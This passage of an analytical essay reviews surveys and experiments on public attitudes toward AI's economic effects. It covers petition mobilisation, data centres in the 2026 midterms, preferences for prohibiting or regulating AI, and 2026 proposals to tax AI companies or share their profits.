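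Politicians have reasons to encourage misplaced blame. A wall or a tariff is easy to explain, as Wu points out, while voters would be hard to persuade that greater efficiency is bad. Voters who want to protect the national economy tend to agree on limiting imports but not on limiting automation. A candidate who opposes offshoring can therefore expect more support from voters than one who opposes automation.

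Acting on the misplaced blame could make things worse for the workers concerned, because voters who resent the profits from automation could end up supporting policies that increase it. The team's *Foreign Affairs* article argues that cutting immigration makes labour more expensive and that trade barriers raise companies' costs, and that both give companies more reason to automate.

Republicans in the 2023 survey gave immigration restrictions their highest rating just after reading scenarios about AI or offshoring. If the rating was similar among those who read about AI, it would suggest that naming the technology doesn't stop people from supporting immigration restrictions, even though AI companies may be easier to blame than factory robots were. Many of these Republicans probably supported the restrictions before reading the scenarios.

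### Politicians expect more from AI than voters do

People who blame AI still need politicians who see the problem in a similar way. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents, using parallel surveys and latent class analysis. Politicians most often saw AI as complementing workers and favoured long-term policies. Citizens were more likely to think AI would replace workers, and preferred protection against short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for important differences in the groups' make-up.

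This is consistent with the finding that Canadians like retraining best, because a person can rate retraining above everything else and still care more about immediate protection than their local councillor does. But the gap could itself cause resentment if people who want their jobs protected keep hearing about courses that won't help them for five years.

Politicians were more doubtful about AI's economic benefits in places where earlier automation had affected many jobs. The researchers infer that politicians may become less supportive of AI as its effects become more visible. Another possible explanation is that these places elect different kinds of people.

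*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of American local officials from 2022 and 2023. Their support for regulating AI rose significantly after ChatGPT came out. They also seem to have become more pessimistic about AI's effects on local jobs and incomes, although the evidence for that is weaker. Their expectations about inequality hardly changed, so a growing belief that AI's gains would go to a few people is unlikely to explain their increased support for regulation.

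In a survey of 1,803 Canadian adults by the Angus Reid Institute (2026), 74% said that no government is truly equipped to regulate AI quickly enough to keep up with it, and 14% believed it could be done. Some of the 74% may want strict rules all the more because they think governments are falling behind, while others may see little point in demanding rules they expect to arrive too late.

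## Whether political messages about AI lead people to sign petitions

People who fear or resent AI may not act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or voting on the issue. Battiston and colleagues studied this step, called mobilisation, in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most of them read one of three political messages about AI, and all of them could then sign a real petition. The resulting paper, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue: Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, reports that two of the messages reduced mobilisation, but the one predicting that AI will destroy jobs and enrich "tech tycoons" did not.

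### Three speeches by an invented politician

The researchers registered their plan in advance and ran the survey between 10 October and 4 November 2024. A control group of 3,304 people read no message. Everyone else read one of three short speeches about automation and AI by an invented politician with no name or party.

- In the *optimistic* speech, the politician predicts higher productivity and new jobs, and promises to promote AI and not let "misplaced fears" stop it.
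- In the *pessimistic* speech, the politician predicts fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits "increasingly concentrated in the hands of tech tycoons". The politician promises to protect workers and "foster a fair and just transition".
- In the *balanced* speech, the politician calls the future uncertain, describes both possibilities, and promises to promote AI while also protecting workers.

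The pessimistic speech therefore combines a threat to jobs, a complaint about who gains and a promise of fair treatment. If it changes people's minds, any of the three could be responsible. Comparing it with the balanced speech doesn't help much to separate them, because the balanced speech also mentions the tycoons and the fair transition. None of the speeches mentions accidents, weapons or any other danger from AI.

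### More demand for intervention, but of no particular kind

In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic speech had its largest effect in Italy, at about 11 points. In Germany, its effect was under 3 points and not statistically significant.

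Participants also gave two arguments for or against intervention in their own words, which a language model sorted by theme. Those who read the pessimistic speech were 12.1 points more likely than the control group to mention job losses, but about as likely to give other arguments against AI, a category that seems to include distrust of AI companies. So they apparently took away the warning about jobs more than the complaint about tycoons. But they could give only two arguments, so some may have mentioned jobs instead of the companies.

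The speeches mostly changed the views of people who had initially disagreed with them. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the other two speeches increased worry about job losses mostly among optimists.

Participants then ticked any number of policies they favoured from a list of nine, which the researchers grouped into five types. The table shows how each speech changed support, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing. It leaves out 541 people who failed an attention check. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

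| Policy | Pessimistic | Balanced | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on firms that use robots | +2.4 | (+0.5) | (−1.6) |
| Constraints on big tech | +2.5 | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| Redistribution | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Education and training | +3.3 | +5.1 | +5.7 |
| Tax credits for innovation | (+0.4) | +3.9 | +3.8 |

The optimistic speech doesn't mention tycoons or people who lose out, yet it increased support for redistribution and for constraints on big tech about as much as the pessimistic one did. A sense of unfairness can't easily explain that. Perhaps reading any speech about AI gets people thinking about policy, and they then endorse more policies.

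The message clearly affected support for only two policies, the robot tax and the tax credits. Support for the robot tax was about 4 points higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, a highly significant difference. It's less certain that the pessimistic speech increased support compared with reading nothing, because that result is borderline when inattentive participants are included. Even so, the speeches shifted support for the robot tax more than Magistro and colleagues' factory story shifted support for a similar tax.

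"Constraints on big tech" combines breaking up the largest companies with stronger regulation of AI and social media, which the survey described in terms of privacy, data collection, face recognition and the spread of information. This is not quite AI oversight in the sense of testing or licensing. The survey did not offer safety tests or a ban as options.

### From 43% to 3%

Next, participants could choose one of three petitions on Change.org, or decline. Each petition repeated the argument of one of the speeches. The pessimistic one called for "policies that protect workers from technological change". The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would worry about being identifiable as one of the first few signers.

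In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition, with 17% choosing the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Across the whole sample, about 43% were willing. Those who were willing received a link to their petition at the end of the survey, and 320 signed, which is about 3% of the sample, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would.

The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Only about 115 people, 1% of everyone surveyed, publicly signed a demand to protect workers from AI.

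Part of the drop may be due to inconvenience. The researchers wanted to show the link as soon as people chose a petition, but the polling company didn't allow it. A signature on Change.org is also public, unlike an answer in an anonymous survey. But signing a petition is one of the easiest political acts, and these people already had the link. Battiston and colleagues note that the same rate across the population would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States. That seems far too optimistic as a forecast, since most Americans will never get a petition about AI from a researcher.

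The signatures were also less divided than people's beliefs. The researchers measure polarisation by multiplying the optimists' share by the pessimists' share and by four. The score is 1 if people split evenly between the two camps with nobody in between, and 0 if either camp is empty. It was 0.33 for the beliefs people expressed at the start of the survey and about 0.17 (4 × 0.12 × 0.36) for the signatures. The two scores measure somewhat different things, though, because a person can be sure that AI will destroy jobs and still prefer a petition with a mix of demands.

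### Which speeches made people less willing to sign

The researchers can't match the 320 signatures to the speeches people read, so their main evidence on mobilisation is what people said they would sign. The table shows percentage-point changes compared with the control group, again with non-significant results in brackets.

| Speech | Any petition | Pessimistic petition | Balanced petition | Optimistic petition |
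|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | (+0.8) | (+0.9) | (+0.8) | (−0.9) |
| Balanced | −3.5 | (−1.4) | (+1.3) | −3.4 |
| Optimistic | −3.0 | −2.3 | (+0.6) | (−1.3) |

The optimistic speech made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition but no more willing to sign the optimistic one. The balanced speech made people less willing to sign the optimistic petition. The pessimistic speech had no detectable effect, though the margin of error allows for anything from a fall of about 2 points in willingness to sign to a rise of about 3.

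So "politicizing AI" reduces willingness to sign if the politician is optimistic about AI or undecided. The paper's subtitle leaves out this condition, but its introduction attributes the fall to "non-pessimistic" messages. Based on this study, one speech attacking AI companies by a union leader or populist probably won't win many extra signatures, but they have no reason to fear losing any.

Even the two reductions are open to doubt. Everyone who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and some people quit at that point. The control group had no such test. If careless people are more likely both to quit at a test and to click "yes, I will sign", the speeches would appear to reduce willingness to sign even if they had no effect. The results became slightly stronger when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income and employment, but this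 can't correct for carelessness. The reductions also roughly doubled when the researchers excluded people who had made several mistakes on the test. They take this as a sign that attentive readers respond more. It could equally mean that careful people sign fewer petitions, because the exclusion removed careless people only from the groups that read a speech.

Comparing the speeches with each other avoids most of this problem, because all three groups faced a test. Willingness to sign was about 4 points higher after the pessimistic speech than after either of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If a politician is going to talk about AI anyway, a pessimistic speech seems to keep more people willing to act.

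The pessimistic speech increased willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people not in work, education or training. These groups overlap, since many in the second are retired, and few people in either have a job for AI to take. This fits the researchers' view that people are concerned about society as a whole rather than themselves. So does their finding that the speeches didn't change how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs. Resentment of tycoons would fit these results just as well. But the researchers looked at more than a dozen groups, so a couple of large effects could be due to chance.

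### One speech, two years too early

When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different speeches no longer differed in their demand for intervention or for any specific policy. Unlike the experiment, real campaigns last for months and involve a known politician, a party and an opponent, and people may care more about who is speaking than about what they say.

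Battiston and colleagues use their results to explain why politicians had said so little about AI. Parties look for issues that divide voters and motivate their own supporters to vote, and AI seemed to do neither. They also cite earlier work in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring or immigration.

The fieldwork ended the day before the 2024 presidential election, when AI was hardly an issue. In April 2026, congressional staff still didn't expect it to matter much in that year's midterm elections. In Punchbowl News' survey of senior staffers, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

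### Whether AI decided votes in November 2026

By the time of the elections, politicians were no longer silent about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, and many candidates were campaigning against them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. It's much less clear that the issue won candidates votes.

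Polls seem to contradict each other on how much AI matters to voters. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found AI was "the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. In an October NBC News poll, 3% considered AI data centres the country's most important issue. Yet data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the exit polls, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

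This is probably because the questions differ. A voter can call five issues "major" but can name only one as the most important. The 1% and 3% figures leave out people for whom AI mattered somewhat, and the exit polls include people who would have voted the same way even if no data centres had been built. None of these questions measures how many people changed their vote.

Exit polls suggest that many people who opposed data centres didn't vote on that issue. CBS News found that most opponents voted for Democrats, but also that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. An opinion shared by both parties' supporters is hard to turn into votes for either. In this respect, the low polarisation that Battiston and colleagues found in 2024 persisted.

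Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that an electorate hostile to data centres punished President Trump and his party for supporting them. It points out that concern about data centres is largely about electricity prices, so some of the people who named the cost of living as their top issue may have had data centres in mind, which is a reasonable objection to the 3% figure. But the piece also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with little to attack. Alternatively, Democrats may have used these advertisements more in places where they were already struggling.

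*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also argues that the backlash affected key races, and notes that well-funded groups supporting AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. But *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing* (Grossmann, 2026) finds that Democrats gained nearly everywhere and that few politicians did much better or worse than their party. If attacking data centres had won many votes, the candidates who did it most should have outperformed their party. The uniform swing could still include a national effect if voters everywhere blamed Trump for AI, but his general unpopularity is a simpler explanation.

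Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in a discussion reported by Mills that voters questioned who would benefit from a rapidly changing economy. He thought they were angry about a loss of control more than about anything specific that AI was doing. One adviser's impression is weak evidence, but it would help explain why so few people treated AI as a voting issue, since it's hard to express a general feeling that the world is moving too fast through a vote.

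When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters still placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In congressional elections, voters weigh AI against the cost of living and their opinions of the president. Local ballot measures let them vote on data centres separately from those concerns, and the side opposing development won 40 of 41.

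## When people want an AI technology restricted or prohibited

A vote against a data centre doesn't show whether people want to restrict what AI systems may do. People might want an AI system forbidden because it threatens jobs, collects private data, discriminates or makes decisions that nobody can explain. One system can have all these faults, so it's hard to tell from an ordinary survey which of them bothers people. In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) separated them with a conjoint experiment on 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China.

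### Which of two algorithms to prohibit

Ehret collected the answers in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and used the word "algorithms" for AI systems of every kind. Participants saw five pairs of algorithms and had to decide which one in each pair should be prohibited. The descriptions varied at random in seven ways:

- how likely the algorithm was to put the participant and similar people out of work
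- whether it would create new jobs, and in which kind of occupation
- whether it collected users' data without consent, with consent, or as the user chose
- how easy it was to understand
- how much it discriminated
- whether it had to make choices between humans and things
- the field of use, such as factories or the law

Nothing in the descriptions concerned economic growth, prices or the owners' profits.

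Participants had to prohibit exactly one of the two algorithms in each pair, whatever they thought of AI, so the experiment can only show which features make a system a more likely target. Ehret goes too far in concluding that people on average "would opt for banning systems that cause unemployment", since some might have banned nothing if allowed. Participants also rated their approval of each algorithm on a seven-point scale, and the ratings closely matched the choices. This suggests that the forced choice probably didn't create the pattern, but people can disapprove of something without wanting it banned.

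The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that participants would prohibit an algorithm, in percentage points. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant. The Indian unemployment figure is for a "somewhat high" risk.

| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | (−7) |
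| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | (0) | (+9) | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | (+4) | (+2) |

(For Chile, the article gives the effect of collecting data without consent as −3 points. This looks like a misprint for −0.3, because the other statistics it reports imply an effect of almost zero.)

Germans, Britons and Chileans also disliked hard-to-understand algorithms more than Chinese and Indian participants did. Neither the field of use nor choices between humans and things made a significant difference.

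The economic effects were fairly similar across countries, while the response to privacy violations and discrimination varied a lot. Ehret suggests that people in richer countries give more weight to non-material concerns. That may be right, but the samples were small (fewer than 200 people per country on average) and came from different sources. The Indian participants were mostly urban, educated men, and the German and Chinese ones came from websites that pay people for small tasks. Some of the differences between countries could therefore reflect who took part.

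Self-interest alone doesn't seem to explain the results. The jobs at risk belonged to the participant and people like them, while the new jobs were for society as a whole, yet the two features had similar effects. In China, new jobs mattered almost twice as much as the risk to existing ones. Participants may still have hoped to get one of the new jobs themselves. Ehret also found that the skill level of a participant's own job didn't change how they responded to the economic features, but this is weak evidence against self-interest, because the descriptions had already told everyone how much the jobs of people like them were at risk.

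### A system that spies and a system that replaces workers

Ehret illustrates the choice with two versions of a workplace system. The first makes the firm more productive and leads to more hiring, but it reports workers' activity to outsiders without their consent. In the second, workers have agreed to the reporting, but the firm uses the productivity gains to replace them. If we treat reporting with workers' consent as harmless, the published estimates give a rough idea of which version people would rather prohibit.

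In Germany, creating jobs lowers the chance that people would prohibit an AI system by 13 points, and collecting data without consent raises it by 22, compared with a system that has no effect on jobs and no ethical faults. A system that does both is 9 points above that baseline, while one that replaces workers is 15 points above it. Germans should therefore be somewhat more likely to prohibit the system that replaces workers, even though collecting data without consent has the largest single effect in the table. If the system that collects data also discriminates, its total rises by another 17 points, and Germans become more likely to prohibit it than the one that replaces workers.

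| Change in the chance of prohibition | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates jobs but spies | +9 | 0 | −9 | −4 | +1 |
| Creates jobs but spies and discriminates | +26 | +10 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Threatens jobs, no ethical faults | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |

If the spying system doesn't discriminate, people in all five countries are more likely to want to prohibit the system that threatens jobs. If it does, Germans lean towards prohibiting the spying system instead, Britons are about evenly divided, and people in the other three countries still lean towards prohibiting the one that threatens jobs. These comparisons assume that the effects simply add up, and each estimate has a margin of error of several points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

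Ehret made a fuller calculation for eight systems and concluded that ethical faults vastly outweigh economic benefits. Germans were more likely than average to prohibit a system with every ethical fault even if it created jobs and put none at risk. The same was true of Britons, though less certainly. But the comparison was uneven, because that system had only two economic advantages and four faults: it took data without consent, discriminated, made choices between humans and money, and was impossible to understand. The smaller example above shows that a threat to jobs can matter more than a single fault.

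Discrimination is a different kind of unfairness from an unfair division of AI's profits. A person can want a biased hiring tool banned without caring who makes money from it. Ehret's experiment shows that economic harm makes people more willing to prohibit a system. It did not test whether an unfair gain does too, because none of the features it varied changed who kept the profits.

### Who wanted AI regulated in 2025

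AI has changed a lot since 2019. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is from December 2025 and is much larger, with at least 2,000 people in each of seven countries. It covered Brazil, South Africa, the United States and four countries that were also in Ehret's experiment (Germany, the UK, India and China). Agreement that AI "requires regulation" averaged 5.3 on a scale of 1 to 7, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

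People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as more of an opportunity, after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age and income. But support didn't rise steadily with perceived risk, because the lowest scores came from people who called AI neither a risk nor an opportunity. Perhaps many of them hadn't thought much about AI. That would fit with the finding that people who correctly answered three factual questions, such as which of four companies develops AI, scored 0.26 points higher than everyone else.

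Income and education made as much difference as perceived risk. People with high incomes scored 0.62 points higher than those with low incomes, and the most educated scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated. We'd expect the opposite if people wanted rules mainly because they resented those who will get rich from AI.

People who resent AI companies should also distrust them. In the main analysis, trust in technology companies made no significant difference. A second analysis simply compared people who agreed that AI needs regulation with everyone else. In that analysis, people with high trust in technology companies had about 1.3 times the odds of agreeing as people with low trust. So people who trusted the companies were, if anything, slightly more likely to favour regulation.

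The finding that ideology doesn't matter should be interpreted cautiously. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology on a single left–right scale that combined three questions, on whether incomes should be more equal or depend more on individual effort, on public or private ownership of business, and on whether the government should make sure that everyone is provided for. People on the left were 0.09 points more supportive of regulation than people in the centre, and people on the right were 0.04 points less supportive, but neither difference was significant.

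This result is evidence against the view that demand for AI rules is really demand for equality. It is weaker evidence about grievance, partly because the researchers don't report the income question separately from the other two. Someone who believes that incomes should depend on effort may still be furious with a company that got rich by copying other people's work. If people on the left resent AI's profits because they are unequal and people on the right resent them because they are unearned, ideology won't predict demand for AI rules even though both groups have a grievance.

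### Safety first, but not everywhere

In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, the most popular design for AI rules puts safety first, gives authority to governments and applies internationally. They estimate that people would choose it about 59% of the time, compared with about 41% for the least popular design, national self-regulation by technology firms to promote innovation.

The preference for safety over innovation was 22 percentage points in the UK, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, where it wasn't statistically significant. In Ehret's results, Germans and Britons also reacted more strongly to privacy violations and discrimination than Indian and Chinese participants did. Because the two studies used such different questions and samples, the shared contrast is unlikely to be a coincidence.

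Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an "elite", people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of the three. The second group's preference for safety was 8.5 points stronger than the elite's, but its preference for government over company control was 8.6 points weaker. The stronger preference for safety could be a sign of grievance, since these people probably expect less from innovation. But people who resented technology companies would probably not be more willing to let them set the rules. A simpler explanation is that the second group also distrusts the government.

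### Egalitarians who like AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, reported results that fit even less well with the idea that people want AI controlled because they dislike inequality. In May 2021 they asked 3,524 US adults whether AI should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". They also measured several cultural values, including egalitarianism, the desire for more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or political power.

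Egalitarians were more supportive of using AI, even AI that automates work, although participants had just read that some people expect such systems to increase unemployment and inequality. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may see automated systems as a check on hierarchies they dislike.

The link between egalitarianism and support for AI may come from how the survey measured egalitarianism. It used only positively worded statements, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have scored as both egalitarian and pro-AI. This could also explain why individualism and a dislike of risk went with more support for AI, even though the three outlooks are so different. However, removing inattentive participants made little difference to the results, which is evidence against this explanation.

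The researchers then modelled how people's background and values affect the benefit they expect from AI, and how all of these affect support for using and governing it. They removed some of these links to see which mattered. The full model explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation, compared with 19% without the links from expected benefit and only 8% without the links from cultural values.

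People who expect AI to be good for them or for society want it used more, but their expectations have little to do with whether they want it regulated. Conservatives expected less benefit than liberals and were also less supportive of government regulation. People with higher incomes expected more benefit and wanted more regulation, as in the seven-country survey. This counts against the idea that people demand rules because they expect to get nothing from AI. But people who expect to benefit may still resent how much more the companies will gain, which the survey didn't measure.

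The survey included one statement close to a grievance, that new technologies are more about making profits than improving people's lives. The researchers combined it with three statements about worry and discomfort into a measure of "techno-skepticism", so the effect of that statement alone is unknown.

People's answers varied with their politics in this American survey and in the German one analysed in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, but not in Lundgren and Tallberg's. The wording may explain why. Americans were considerably more supportive of careful management than of regulation "by the government", and the German survey asked about legal requirements. Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI "requires regulation", which a conservative can more easily agree with than regulation by the government. The German analysis also measured politics by the party people intended to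 vote for, which isn't the same as their views on income and ownership.

### Arguments about workers and arguments about growth

The studies so far mix economic reasons for control with others. In *Unpacking Technological Risks*, the political scientists Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego look at the economic reasons alone. They use the term "technological protectionism" for policies that restrict technology to protect workers, as distinct from retraining and compensation for lost jobs. They also separate the fear of losing one's job to a machine from "technostress", the strain of coping with new technology, and from general unease about technology at work.

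*Technological risk and policy preferences* found that most workers in Spain thought new technologies had a positive effect on the workplace, and only a minority were concerned.

Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, tested which arguments change people's minds about protectionist policies. In March and April 2023 they surveyed about 3,500 people in each of five countries: Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland. Participants gave their views on six policies:

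- giving unions or workers more power over whether and how firms adopt new technology
- making it harder for firms to adopt technology that reduces pay or jobs
- raising taxes and tightening regulation on firms whose software, robots or algorithms do their workers' jobs
- restricting how companies monitor workers digitally
- regulating platform companies such as Uber more strongly
- raising taxes on large internet retailers such as Amazon

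One group read only the policies. A second group also read about who each policy could protect, such as older and less educated workers. A third read about each policy's possible downside, which was slower growth, higher prices or worse service. A fourth read both arguments.

Kuo and Gallego found overall support for more regulation. An argument about protecting workers raised support slightly, and an argument about costs lowered it by more. The effects added up, so people who read both arguments were less supportive than people who read neither. The results were very similar in all five countries.

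People may have cared about workers just as much as about growth, even though this result seems to be bad news for anyone campaigning for restrictions on workers' behalf. The policy targeted technologies "if they reduce salaries or jobs", so readers could already see whom it would protect. They may therefore have learned less from the argument about workers than from the one about lost growth. In Magistro and colleagues' factory experiment, however, everyone read about both prices and jobs, and prices still mattered a great deal.

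None of the arguments included the claim that companies were gaining unfairly. The closest was about protecting small shops from Amazon, and even that left out how Amazon had won. A message like Jeffrey's, in which the rich gain at workers' expense, might have done better.

People whose jobs were easier to automate weren't clearly more supportive of the policies, but people who *felt* at risk were somewhat more supportive. Answers to the union, adoption and robot-tax questions tended to correlate, while views on Amazon and platform companies formed a separate pattern. So people who want to restrain powerful companies don't always want to slow automation. A grievance against big technology companies could raise support for restraining them without affecting support for slowing automation.

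### Regulation without restriction, and prohibition with conditions

People who want AI regulated don't always want it restricted. Half of the proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment were meant to strengthen innovation, and people still tended to support them. Estimated support ranged from about 4.5 for the least popular design to about 4.8 for the most popular, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. Chinese participants agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation and had the weakest preference for safety. Some of them may have been thinking of rules that help the industry grow. Unlike some polls on stopping AI development, the survey didn't offer a ban as an option.

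People who want a ban may be a different group from people who want rules, or they may just be more worried. A study summarised by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, supports the second possibility, since seeing AI as risky and trusting the government predicted support both for slowing AI's development and for banning some systems. The finding on trust seems to conflict with the seven-country survey, where trust in government made no difference to support for regulation. The reason may be that a ban needs somebody to enforce it, while people can agree that AI requires regulation without considering who would enforce it. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should make the rules, people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for government control.

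Ehret's results suggest that many demands for prohibition are conditional. Germans were much more likely to prohibit a system that took data without consent or discriminated, and safety regulation could fix both faults without banning the system. Regulation couldn't remove the threat to jobs, but new jobs might make up for much of it. When the two economic effects are added together, a system that both threatens people's jobs and creates new ones is about as likely to face prohibition as one that does neither in Germany, the UK, Chile and India (within about 3 points), and 6 points less likely in China. However, participants had no reason to doubt that the new jobs would appear. Most Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a company that promised new ones would have trouble persuading them.

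## Taxing AI companies and sharing their profits

People who object to who gets AI's profits can seek a share of the money, which is a more direct remedy than prohibition. American politicians proposed several ways to do this in 2026. Some of these proposals would also slow the spread of AI or give the public a say in what AI companies do, so the distinction between sharing gains and restricting technology isn't always clear.

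### A public fund that owns half of each company

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a collection of investments that a government owns. His announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a one-time tax that the largest AI companies would pay in shares instead of cash. The argument for it is that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so it would be unfair for its owners to keep all the proceeds.

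According to the senator's summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would have 90 days to hand over 50% of its shares once its AI business brought in $200 million a year. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public would own half of the AI business only.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety, and others to representatives of labour, privacy and public safety. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that harm Americans. With exactly half the votes, they could stop anything that needs a majority of shareholders, but couldn't pass anything that all the other shareholders opposed. The bill would therefore create a form of AI oversight as well as a way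 to share profits, and people could support it for either reason.

Each year the fund would pay 5% of its value to the Treasury. The senator estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion, and 5% of that is $350 billion, or slightly over $1,000 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. The bill also allows spending on health care, education and housing, but paying everybody $1,000 would use nearly all the money.

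The fund would hold shares, so it would need to raise this cash from dividends or by selling some of them. If it received no dividends and sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years, and the commissioners could no longer block decisions by themselves. If AI shares fell, the public would bear half of the loss in value because it would own half of each company, and the annual payment would shrink too. The senator's claim that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses leaves out this loss to the public, although the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

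The summary notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed public funds with a stake in AI, but neither passage it quotes mentions taking half of a company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a slower transfer in 2021. Large companies would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). At that rate, existing owners would lose half of their stake in about 28 years.

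### Taxes on AI use and on electricity

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to tax sales instead. Under the bill described in his *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay a tax on either the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. Tokens are the small pieces of text AI companies use to bill customers. The money would fund a new agency that creates jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, and care for children and the elderly. The tax rate would rise if unemployment rose.

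This tax resembles a robot tax, but for most AI it doesn't depend on whether anyone loses a job. A hospital that uses AI to help its nurses and a call centre that uses it to replace its staff would generate the same tax for each dollar they spent. The bill makes an exception for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company using such a model pays the tax, but only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs, which somebody would have to determine.

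Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, argues that the tax would raise little if AI did not replace millions of workers. That seems doubtful, because a company could still sell a great deal of AI that helps people do their jobs. The bill would tax those sales too, though at a lower rate than if unemployment rose.

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) accepts that a tax may slow big companies' adoption of AI and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt. The tax is therefore partly meant to restrict AI use. It could also raise the price of AI products. Magistro and colleagues found that people care a lot about prices when they judge automation, so the tax might lose some of its appeal if customers ended up paying it.

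In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, calls for a tax on the energy that data centres use, with bigger centres paying more, alongside higher taxes on corporations and wealth. The revenue would help pay for universal health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and more generous unemployment insurance. An energy tax is probably easier to measure than a tax on AI's effects, since electricity is already metered. But energy use is only loosely related to profit, so a very profitable company with efficient chips could pay less than a less successful rival.

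A "digital dividend" is simpler than any of these. The government taxes large technology companies and pays the money to the public in cash, without owning shares or creating jobs.

### What Americans said about sharing the gains

Sharing AI's gains is popular in every American poll that asked about it, but the polls rarely mentioned what it might cost.

In a survey run on its own behalf in June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about a law that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 69% were in favour, including 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans.

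A randomly chosen part of the sample saw a version that attributed the proposal to Senator Sanders, and 64% supported it, 5 points fewer than in the group that didn't see his name. Republican support was 11 points lower, at 48%. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the 5-point gap is about 5 points either way, so naming Sanders may have made little or no difference to overall support. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* notes that the share who "strongly" supported the plan was 3 points higher with the name.

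The question described the plan as a transfer, not a tax or a seizure. It left out the $1,000, the commissioners' power to block decisions, and any argument against the plan, such as the loss to people whose pensions hold technology shares. Kuo and Gallego's experiment in Europe suggests that support would be lower if people heard about the downsides.

In the Johns Hopkins survey, 60% of Democrats, 52% of Republicans and 52% of independents supported the digital dividend. Democrats and Republicans differed by 8 points, compared with 23 for the stock transfer, perhaps because taxing companies is more familiar than taking half their stock.

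*65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports on a survey commissioned by Just Capital, a non-profit that polls people on how companies should behave. In the survey, 65% of respondents thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Support was 75% among Democrats, 62% among Republicans and 57% among independents. It reached 78% to 80% among people aged 25 to 44.

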